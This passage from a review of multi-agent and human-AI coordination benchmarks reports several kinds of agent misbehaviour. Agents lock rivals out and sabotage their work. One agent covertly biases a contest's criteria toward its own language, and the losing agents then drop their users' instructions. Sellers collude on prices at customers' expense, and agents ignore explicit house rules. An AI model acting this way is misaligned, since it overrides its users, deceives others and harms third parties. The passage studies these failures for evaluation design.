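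| Model | Assembled: coordinator | Assembled: peer-to-peer team | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: peer-to-peer team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's team nearly matched its coordinator when each caller gave all the facts, but trailed it by 36 points when the facts were scattered. The team's main problem was getting information to the agent that needed it. Opus 5's team trailed its coordinator by 12 points in one version of the test and 14 in the other, so scattered information can't be its main problem.

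Silent teams did as well as peer-to-peer teams or better for four of the five models. In runs of the same scenarios with Opus 5, silent teams succeeded with 81.0% of patients and talking teams with 69.5%. With Qwen3.8-Max, the figures were 80.9% and 76.5%. The silent agents could still read the shared notes and calendar, so they were not fully isolated from each other. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, 2026) showed that such a channel can be enough for agents to coordinate. Two agents each held half of a computation and had access to a store that their prompts presented as private scratch space. No prompt mentioned other agents, yet in some runs the two succeeded jointly, and only through the store.

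This explains how teams could manage without messages, but not why messages made Opus 5 perform worse. The harness may be part of the reason. In the clinic, sending a message ended the agent's turn, so an agent that consulted a colleague before booking left its caller waiting. A test that let agents keep working in the same turn after sending a message would show how much this mattered.

GPT-5.6 Terra was the exception, with 63.4% for silent teams and 66.6% for talking ones. But its silent agents often returned empty replies, and the harness retired an agent after five in a row, so calls from at least 63 of the 2,090 urgent patients went unanswered. If the agents would otherwise have booked all of these patients, the unanswered calls would account for about 3 points of the 3.2-point difference.

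### Ability, disposition or instruction

The researchers then added three rules to every clinic agent's instructions. An agent should not put an urgent patient on the waiting list or use any other alternative to a same-day visit. If it learns something about a patient from another caller, such as a relative, it should look up that patient and act. It should also book the appointment before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. Without the extra rules, their coordinators had reached 84.3% and 74.2%.

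A lack of ability to coordinate can't explain much of the teams' original shortfall, because the same models with the same tools and calendar later succeeded with more than nine patients in ten. The teams may instead have lacked the disposition to coordinate or clear instructions.

Under the original instructions, agents were already supposed to move a routine booking when a sicker patient clearly needed the slot, and to inform the colleague who had made it rather than ask permission. But the instructions also described a waiting list and assigned clinical escalation to the nurses' telephone line, so an agent could find some support for not acting. Coordinators did better with the same standing procedure, which suggests that unclear instructions were not the whole problem.

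That leaves disposition, meaning what a model tends to do when its instructions leave room for judgement. In 75% of the cases where Opus 5 agents missed a deadline in the assembled version, they had booked the patient on a later day rather than displace someone. In the scattered version, for 80% of the patients whose deadlines they missed, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run. The agents seem to have been reluctant to disturb existing bookings. Ownership of the bookings may have contributed. A coordinator working alone owned all the routine bookings, but in a team many belonged to other agents, and the booking system asked for confirmation before an agent cancelled a colleague's booking.

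Sonnet 5's shortfall had more to do with missing information. For more than half of the patients it missed in the scattered version, no single agent ever had all the facts. A rule about acting on news from relatives also mattered more for Sonnet 5 than for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 scored 91.8% with a set of instructions that included the rule and 82.9% with a set that told agents to search the calendar only once. Opus 5's scores with the two sets were within two points of each other.

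So Opus 5's shortfall was mostly one of disposition, and instructions could correct it. But the extra rules probably also improved booking in general. The Opus 5 coordinator missed about 16% of patients even though it had nobody to coordinate with, and the team's 24.8-point gain closed its 13.8-point gap with the coordinator and put it 11.0 points ahead. Testing the coordinator with the same rules would show how much of the original gap remains, but Paliskara and colleagues did not do this.

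The rules also fit this clinic closely. One includes the hint that relatives' records are under the caller's family name, which is useful in these scenarios. The researchers report the improvement on the same 24 scenarios that revealed the failures, so a new set would be a fairer test of whether the rules generalise.

### One request in a group order

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arrange a shared meal or trip for 4, 8 or 16 people, and one user has an unusual request that affects the others. In one case, Darius, who has coeliac disease, has written a note asking his colleagues not to spend the team's budget on expensive certified gluten-free food for him. Two gluten-free side dishes are enough for him, and he wants the others to eat well. An order that follows the note costs $91.90, and the budget is $92. Only his assistant can read the note, and the order must be placed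 within 21 minutes.

Coordinators honoured such requests about twice as often as peer-to-peer teams, and silent teams rarely did. In 94–99% of completed orders, the requesting user's assistant had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was in that agent's context at checkout in only 47–67%. The harness delivered messages after an agent finished its current turn, so an agent could pay before it saw them. Teams honoured the request in 56–68% of orders where the buying agent had seen it and in 19–36% of orders where it had not.

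The agents also undid one another's work. In 65–77% of runs, depending on the model, an agent edited the order in a way that violated the request, for example by removing the item the user wanted. One run with Sonnet 5 had 519 such edits. A Claude Opus 5 judge found that an agent made an unfounded claim about a person in more than half of the Claude runs. The researchers did not establish that either behaviour caused the low scores.

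House rules against early checkout and against changing other people's items helped somewhat, raising Opus 5 teams from 44% to 58% and Sonnet 5 teams from 37% to 61%. The rules required approval before changing another person's items, but more than 90% of the harmful edits to those items still came before any message from the owner's assistant. Unlike the clinic agents, these agents often ignored an explicit instruction.

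A rule in the software worked better. The researchers took runs that had failed and ran them again in several ways:

| Change to the failed run | Opus 5 runs that now succeeded | Sonnet 5 runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on items and approval from each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

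The first row is a control, in which nearly half of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when repeated without any change. A remedy that "rescued" 45% of failures would therefore have had no effect. Having a lead helped a lot with the computing budget but made no difference here, because the lead could also check out before reading its messages.

Variation between identical runs also matters for newer benchmarks. *MAC-Bench* (2026) tests single agents and teams on 48 linked business and software tasks, but runs each system only once per task with a given model. If a system succeeds on half the tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, which could hide a coordination gap unless it is large.

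The coordinator in *Worse Together* is a baseline and may not be a remedy. Colleagues may be happy to share one assistant to arrange dinner, but rival companies would not give one agent all their plans. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers have mostly optimised current systems to serve one dominant user, so an agent that serves many may have problems of its own. Where people won't share an agent, they may find it easier to agree on protections built into a shared cart or calendar than on a leader.

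### Building a game in a swarm

In Anthropic's 12-hour game-building experiment, described earlier, each of the 10 to 80 agents had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. For each of five models, the company measured the fraction of proposed changes that the swarm merged into the main version, and code sharing, or how far agents worked on the same files.

If an agent wrote a share p of a file, the code sharing for that file is 1 − p, the share that others wrote. The agent's overall score is an average across files, in which each file counts in proportion to p:

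C = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p.

Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Others wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, so

C = (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

A simple average of the two files would give 0.5. The weighting lowers the score because most of this agent's contribution is in a file it nearly owns. An agent that works only on its own files scores 0, and one that makes small contributions to many files written by others scores close to 1.

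The merged fraction fell as swarms grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Code sharing was fairly low for every model, and only Sonnet 5 had both relatively high code sharing and a high merged fraction.

Either measure alone can mislead. Ten agents could merge every change without ever looking at one another's work, much as Opus 4.8 agents avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files, and they could have high code sharing just because they constantly overwrite the same file. Low sharing can reflect good planning if the agents first agree on how their files will connect, as human programmers often do. Even together, the measures don't show whether the parts fit. None of the swarms produced a good game, so an evaluation also needs to test the finished product.

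Naming a chief executive had a small effect, which is consistent with the merge queue result, where a lead without guidance did not help. The result was different for the computing budget, where the lead had a clear aim and the other agents had instructions to follow its decisions.

### Incompatible instructions

Some users have incompatible goals. In another experiment, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. The agents did not know about one another at first. They had four hours and administrator-level control of the shared machine. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model.

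Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all the agents agreed on how to resolve the matter. Some runs never settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. Outcomes were better when agents realised that their rivals were following different instructions.

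Mythos-class agents often locked the other agents out, then reversed this before agreeing to a truce. An evaluator who scores only the final outcome would rate such a run as highly as one in which no agent used force. Scores should also record the worst action during the run and how long its effects lasted.

A truce may not serve the users either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust reasoned privately that it should propose criteria that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The agents coordinated skilfully, and more peacefully than in a lockout, but they made a decision that their users should have made. In many other truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, which seems better when the users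 are available. An evaluation could count those truces separately.

### When successful coordination harms others

Anthropic's pricing game is the clearest case in which coordination is undesirable. Three to eight agents sold the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In this setup, which economists call Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price approaches the wholesale price.

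Suppose four sellers pay 10 for an item and 100 customers each want one. If all four charge 14, each sells 25 and makes a profit of 100. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 gets every customer and makes 399. The others then have to respond, and competition pushes the price toward 10 and profits toward zero. If the sellers agree not to undercut each other, they can keep a joint profit of 400, all of it at the customers' expense.

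Anthropic's agents began to collude almost as soon as they had a private channel, and they had explicit price floors by the third round. When the company removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers that compete fully in this game also end up with the same price. Sellers that collude keep the price well above the wholesale cost.

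The sellers with the private channel did very well by the definitions used in most coordination tests, because they shared information, agreed on a plan and raised the group's payoff. A benchmark that scored only the sellers' joint profit would rank them above honest competitors. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, similarly found that teams of agents in simulated firms met business goals better than single agents but behaved less in line with human values. Coordination scores therefore need to include effects on people outside the team, such as customers, wherever the team can gain at their expense.

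### Simulated users and designed scarcity

These environments are still artificial. Scripts or language models play most of the users, who are by design too busy to talk to one another. Language models helped write every scenario in *Worse Together*, and the scenarios always contain a shortage or a conflict. Each team runs on copies of one model, and copies tend to make the same choices, whereas agents in a real office may come from several companies. The agents also have no history together and no reputation to protect.

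Some parts are less artificial than this suggests. Merge-queue agents work on copies of real code and run real tests. The scores for the computing budget depend on values that Paliskara and colleagues assigned to the jobs, but when they rescored the runs with 1,000 other sets of values in the same order of priority, the number of scenarios that the coordinator won hardly changed. It also makes sense to design scarcity into a test, because agents with plenty of money and time have little need to coordinate. Waiting for shortages to arise by chance would use many more tokens, and a single pass through the 74 MAMUBench scenarios with Opus 5 peer-to-peer teams already takes about 3.4 billion.

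These tests therefore measure how agents behave when a conflict arises, not how often conflicts arise. Opus 5 teams honoured the special request 44 percentage points less often than the coordinator did. If one group order in 20 contains such a request, and both setups handle the other orders equally well, the average loss across all orders is about 2 points. In a clinic that is full every morning, conflicts would be frequent, so the average loss would be much closer to the measured gap.

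The choice of scenarios may also exaggerate the gap. During development, the researchers kept clinic scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle with about 80% success, to make sure a single agent could do the task. This is a reasonable control for competence, but it selects scenarios based on the performance of one side of the comparison. Some scenarios may have passed because the coordinator was lucky or because they suited a single agent. Choosing scenarios with one set of models and measuring the gap with another would reduce this problem.

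These objections cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on the remedies. An agent that can pay before reading its messages could make the same mistake with a real cart, whoever wrote the messages. A platform can also test a checkout guard on real orders by switching it on for only some groups.

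## Whether tests between AI agents say anything about human partners

Nearly all the experiments so far paired agents with other agents, and researchers disagree about whether the results apply to human partners. The results should apply if working with humans relies on the same abilities as working with agents, as Khatua and colleagues suppose. The Jinja2 failure fits this view, since the false report about the default would probably have misled a human programmer too.

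The opposing view is that people have to take part in the test, because they follow different conventions, work at different speeds and make different mistakes than agents do. An agent can read 3,000 words of messages in seconds, whereas a colleague might skim them or reply hours later. Two agents may also work well together only because they are alike, in which case their score exaggerates how well either would work with a person.

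### Private conventions

The doubt about AI partners comes from research on agents that learned games from scratch. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard et al., 2020) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test of both self-play and play with unfamiliar partners. Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so players do better when they give them extra meanings. Suppose two copies of an agent learn that a hint about red cards means "play your newest card". They do well together, but a person would think the hint was only about which cards are red, and a separately trained agent might use blue for the same purpose. Bard and colleagues found that agents with good self-play scores could do very badly with agents from other training runs.

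In *Other-Play*, Hu and colleagues (2020) tried to remove conventions that rest on arbitrary labels. Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. In self-play, a pair can settle on lever 4 and score 1 every time, while a pair from another training run settles on lever 7. If agents from many such runs meet at random, they match about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11.

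Other-Play shuffles the labels of interchangeable options separately for each player during training. In one game, two players score only if they pull the same lever, and nine levers are worth 1 point while a tenth is worth 0.9. After shuffling, "lever 4" no longer means the same lever to both players, so choosing any of the nine scores 0.11 on average. The tenth lever stands out under every shuffle, so both agents learn to pull it and always score 0.9. Hu and colleagues reported that this method improved Hanabi play with separately trained agents and, in a preliminary test, with people. But Other-Play only removes an agent's arbitrary habits and doesn't teach it the habits that people have. For example, a person might pull lever 1 because it comes first.

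*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) paired AI agents with people in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Agents that were strong in self-play did worse with people than with copies of themselves, because they had learned to expect a partner that played as they did. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with people. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse et al., 2021) got good results with people by training an agent with a varied pool of artificial partners, including partly trained ones.

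The original objection still applies to language models, though less strongly, because they learn from human text and can explain themselves in words. The two Grok 3 agents in the maze experiment used different coordinate systems without noticing, although either could have explained its system in a sentence.

### Scoring a person and an AI together

A test with a human partner needs two solo baselines. Let H be the person's score alone, A the AI's score alone and T the team's score. Researchers call T − H human augmentation, and T − max(H, A), the team's lead over the better of the two, human-AI synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people saw an AI's prediction for each case. The researchers used the same interface for different tasks, with these results for two of them:

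| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

On the hotel reviews, the AI helped people a great deal but would have done better alone. When the AI is the stronger partner, synergy is the negative of the coordination gap, so this team had a gap of 4 points.

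Either team could have scored higher than its better member. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds, and a team that always knew which one to believe could reach those figures. The bird team came fairly close. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are worse than the AI tend to overrule it when it is right.

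The meta-analysis covered 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Teams of a person and an AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the stronger partner working alone (g = −0.23). Teams outperformed the stronger partner when that was the person (g = 0.46) but not when it was the AI (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

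Most of those systems predate current language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI, and found much the same pattern. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Synergy was higher where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this is a correlation across quite different studies. The agents may also have made mistakes in collecting the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

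Only 171 of the 1,955 effects (9%) include a score for the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether the team does better than the AI would by itself.

The better-of-two baseline is also slightly too demanding in small experiments. Suppose the person, the AI and the team all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The higher of the two solo measurements will average about 73%, so the team will seem about 3 points worse even though its true accuracy is the same. This may account for some of the average loss.

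People in these experiments may also have had little chance to learn how reliable the AI was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, found tentative evidence of higher synergy in studies where participants were told how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people got this feedback and with negative synergy when they didn't. A single session without feedback may therefore underestimate how well a person and an AI would perform after working together for months.

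Synergy alone is a poor measure of an AI's coordination skill. As models overtake people on more tasks, the baseline will more often be the AI's solo score, and the team may fall short of it because of the person's errors. A fairer comparison of two models would match their solo scores, as with AI pairs, and test both models with similar groups of people.

### The ability to work with an AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, asked whether the people who are good at a task are also the people who are good at doing it with an AI. They analysed data from 667 participants who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI's help. Their method, item response theory, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

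P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A person with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on a question with b = 0 and a 27% chance on one with b = 2. Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and another for working with an AI.

GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but Vaccaro and colleagues would call them augmentation because they are measured against the person working alone. The small difference between the two models suggests that how well a model performs alone only partly predicts how much it helps a person.

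The two abilities also turned out to be distinct. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), a statistical model that separated them predicted answers better than one that did not, by 50.9 units on a standard scale, about five times the standard error. The people who gained most on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain most on questions it could not (a correlation of 0.80). This suggests that "collaborative ability" is more than readiness to copy the AI's answer, which should help only on questions the AI can solve.

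People's theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes, predicted their success with the AI but not their success alone. Similarly, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini both solve mazes alone but differ greatly in pairs. The result with people concerns the person's skill rather than the model's, however, so a model's score with people will depend on which people take part, just as the score in an ad hoc teamwork test depends on the pool of teammates.

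### Tests in which the user also acts

In the experiments above, the person mostly accepted or rejected advice. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests tasks in which both sides have to act. For example, a telephone company's agent helps a customer whose mobile data has stopped working. The agent can look up the account and turn on roaming, but only the customer can check the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. A language model plays the customer and has 30 tools for reading and changing the settings of a simulated phone.

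The benchmark also has a mode without a user, in which the agent controls the phone itself. Success on a single attempt fell by around 20% from this mode to the normal one. This drop is like a coordination gap, because the problem stays the same but someone else controls the phone. In the normal mode, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%, but both models are now well out of date.

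Barres and colleagues designed the simulated customer to be reliable. It acts mainly when the agent asks it to, and the phone's actual state determines what it can report. It made errors in 16% of conversations, compared with 40% for the simulated shoppers in an earlier version of the benchmark. But reliability here means following the script, whereas a real customer may change three settings before calling, or claim to have restarted the phone when they haven't. The 20% drop therefore measures how well an agent guides a partner who follows instructions.

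*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) pairs agents with both simulated and real users. Each pair plans a trip, writes the related-work section of a paper or analyses a table of data. Both partners can edit the shared document at any time and send several messages in a row, and the system notifies each when the other changes something. A person can therefore interrupt the agent, which is impossible in a test with fixed turns.

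With real users, the best collaborative agents produced better results than fully autonomous ones in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related-work sections. Users judged the results, and people may favour work they helped produce. The collaborative agents were also compared only with an AI working alone, so the results don't show whether the person needed the AI.

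The results were less favourable in the simulated condition, at least for GPT-4o. Working alone, it delivered a travel plan in 87.3% of runs, with an average quality of 0.591. With a simulated user, it delivered one in 74.5% of runs, with an average quality of 0.641. These quality scores cover only delivered plans. If a missing plan counts as zero, the averages are 0.52 alone and 0.48 with the user. The real and simulated conditions used different measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but taken separately they could easily lead to opposite conclusions about whether collaboration helps.

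Shao and colleagues also measure how evenly the partners share the initiative, meaning the messages that direct the work or settle a common understanding. If one partner sends a share p of these messages,

H_init = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

An even split of the directing scores 1, and a split of 90% to 10% scores 0.47. GPT-4o and its simulated user scored 0.42 on travel planning and 0.10 on data analysis, so one side did nearly all the directing. The score doesn't show which side directed more, or whether that side should have.

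### What simulated users make possible

Simulating people makes some tests practical. *LLM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduced PeopleJoin, in which an agent has to find out who in an organisation of 2 to 20 simulated members knows something, ask them, and put together an answer. The tasks come from existing collections of database questions and documents to summarise, so the researchers know what information an answer needs and can decide who holds each piece. Running 100 such questions on ten agents with real people in a 20-member organisation would mean keeping 20 people available through 1,000 conversations.

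Simulation also lets researchers repeat an episode with one thing changed. In one task from Muses-Bench, the benchmark in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, an agent schedules a meeting for several simulated users. Yang and colleagues reran the same meetings with a single organiser who spoke for everyone and answered from their calendars. The success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models tested. Since the calendars had not changed, the difficulty must have come largely from dealing with several users separately.

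But the choice of simulator can change the result. Yang and colleagues also replaced DeepSeek-V3, which normally plays the users, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. These are the success rates when users revealed their availability only if asked:

| Agent | Users played by DeepSeek-V3 | Users played by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 73.8% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.4% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 49.1% |

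Qwen3-30B had a clear lead with one set of simulated users but none with the other. Yang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini following its negotiation instructions less reliably. Real colleagues don't always negotiate reliably either, so it isn't obvious which result is closer to what would happen with human partners. People rated 60 sampled cases from the benchmark as mostly plausible, but they were judging the situations and the agents' replies, so their ratings don't show that the simulated users behaved as people would.

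### The same tasks with people and with simulators

A simulated user is an AI partner in a human role, so replacing it with a person while keeping the agent and the task the same is the most direct test of whether results with AI partners carry over to human partners. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* with τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench. They had 451 people and 31 language models play airline or shop customers in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the customer-service agent throughout.

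The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. With most general-purpose models as customers it did better, reaching 77.8% at the top. The simulated customers made the job easier by giving complete information at the start and rarely pushing back. GPT-4o, for example, differed from people in these ways:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
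| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour had the opposite effect, producing lower success rates than people did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction following. A simulator could therefore produce roughly the right success rate for the wrong reasons. On 50 tasks, a prompt based on the findings made GPT-5-mini more humanlike in some respects but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

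People also disagreed with the automatic scoring. They judged 70.6% of the tasks it marked as failed to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successful to be failures or only partial successes. People's judgement isn't always better, because a customer can't see a wrong entry in the shop's database. But a benchmark that checks only the database can miss what the customer cares about.

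Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared people and simulators on 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent had never solved in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had always solved. The average success rate with the simulator was therefore 50% by design, and the average with people in the United States was close to it, at 45.2%. But the two rates differed widely at some levels of difficulty, and these errors partly cancel out in the average. With people, the agent solved 30.8% of the tasks it had never solved with the simulator, and only 39.0% of those it had solved 60% of the time with the simulator.

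Selection explains part of the first difference. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so a fresh set of simulated runs would also have produced some successes. Selection can't easily explain the second, because chance would tend to move results on those tasks towards the benchmark's average of about 68%, not down to 39%. However, neither figure is precise, because there were only three tasks per level.

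Seshadri and colleagues also found a success rate of 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a single simulated customer can't represent both groups. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second comes from only 22 people.

Researchers have developed ways to score simulators for realism, but these also miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulated user, such as dropping the user's constraints, approving broken work or favouring one agent. Three earlier sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten. Simulated users that approved broken work even received higher combined scores than normal ones. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but this is less impressive because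 they had chosen the faults themselves.

They then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the original users. A simulator can therefore be good enough for choosing between agents without being a good model of a person, and a realistic one may still rank agents badly.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), a study of simulated shoppers, similarly recommends using them for early testing but not for measuring satisfaction or preference.

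### Which results carry over

Success rates with AI partners don't carry over directly to human partners. GPT-5.2 scored up to 14 points higher with an AI customer than with people. Even when the averages agree, as in *Lost in Simulation*, results on individual tasks can differ widely. The people in both studies were playing a role from written instructions, so customers with their own money at stake may differ from simulators even more.

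The kinds of failure seen between agents carry over better to human partners. With real users, Collaborative Gym recorded communication failures in 65% of cases and failures of situational awareness (the agent's grasp of the shared work) in 40%. Pairs of agents on CooperBench also ignored questions and lost track of what their partner was doing. However, the agents in Collaborative Gym ran on models from 2024, and newer ones may fail less often. Protections built into software, such as the checkout guard on a shared cart, should also work with people.

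Results that depend on two copies thinking alike, such as high matching scores in games without messages, probably don't carry over.

The mazes, CooperBench and MAMUBench pair agents only with other agents, so they don't show whether the coordination gaps they found also occur with human partners. The gaps apply to human partners only if Khatua and colleagues' hypothesis is right that the same abilities matter with agents and with people. Researchers could test this by adding human partners to the proposed maze comparison of models with equal solo scores. If the hypothesis is right, the models that do best with agents should also do best with people.

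Such a test would be expensive but possible. If pairs succeed about half the time, measuring the difference between two models to within 10 percentage points takes about 200 people per model. Five models would need about 1,000 people, roughly twice as many as took part in the τ-bench study.

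## Whether isolated tests predict behaviour in realistic settings

People who deploy a team of agents usually have to judge it from tests of something simpler, such as how one agent behaves alone, how copies of it play a short game, or how a similar team did in a simulation. There is fairly strong evidence that one agent's behaviour is a poor guide to a group's. Results are mixed on whether behaviour in short games predicts behaviour in longer tasks, and there is little evidence yet on whether laboratory results hold in deployment.

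### From one agent to a group

The clearest example is Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, described earlier, in which groups of four agents had to pool their facts to choose between two options. Single agents with all the facts were nearly always right, whichever model they ran. Their scores therefore could not have predicted that Mythos 5 groups would succeed about 85% of the time and the other groups only 17% to 36%.

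A run counted as correct only if the right option won a majority of the four votes. Four agents voting at random would achieve this 31% of the time (5 of 16 cases), since a tie is not a majority. The groups that scored 36% therefore did little better than chance. The groups that scored 17% did clearly worse, presumably because the facts everyone knew favoured the wrong option and the agents kept returning to them.

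Anthropic also tested whether single agents could cope with a liar. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. When the rate was higher, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

In one task the listener has to doubt a source, while in the other a group member has to take a lone dissenter seriously. Making a model more suspicious in general might therefore improve its score with the scouts but make its groups perform worse. However, Mythos 5 did well at both tasks, so the test with scripted scouts would have been some help in choosing between these models.

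### Habits that do harm only in numbers

Some group failures come from behaviour that is harmless in one agent. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, named "mvp-game-loop". The name is sensible and would cause no trouble if only one agent chose it.

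In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million job requests and 117 accepted jobs. An agent that polls this often may get its job in sooner, but when all the agents do it, they flood the system they depend on.

A solo test measures how often an agent makes a bad choice. A group's risk also depends on whether its members make the bad choice together. Suppose that each of 30 agents makes a costly mistake with probability 0.1. On average three of them make it, however alike they are. But the variance of that number is

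np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of agents, p is the probability of a mistake and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.6 agents, so a run with ten failures is very unlikely. If the agents always act alike, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation is 9. Then nobody fails in nine runs out of ten, and all 30 fail in the tenth. The solo error rate is 10% either way.

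Solo tests could reveal some of this if researchers ran the same agent many times and recorded how often its choices matched, as well as how often they were right. Thirty separate runs of one agent would probably have revealed the popular branch name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own did, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on Claude. An estimate of ρ from identical copies is therefore probably too high for a mixed group.

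### Teams that behave worse than their members

Shen and colleagues tested whether a model that follows its developer's ethical guidelines when working alone also follows them in a team. They used 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. Ten are requests for a proposal from a consultancy, in scenarios based on conduct that US federal agencies had taken action against, such as a bank's discriminatory lending. The other two are requests for software. One is for a news recommender for a site where false stories attract the most views. The other is for a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, while keeping costs down.

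With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Refusals explain only part of the ethics gap. A single agent that refuses to write a proposal gets a perfect ethics score, and single agents refused more often than teams. But removing all the refusals only reduced the single agents' lead from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. A language model did this scoring, so the researchers also had people rate 74 proposals without knowing where they came from. These raters gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

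In the logs, agents with a broad role raised the ethical concerns, while agents with a narrow role, such as financial projections, usually did not. Some agents ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the colleagues who had sent them. These patterns may explain how the concerns got lost.

Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with the newer Opus 4.5. The table, calculated from their regression, shows how ethics scores on a scale from 0 to 1 changed with the upgrade:

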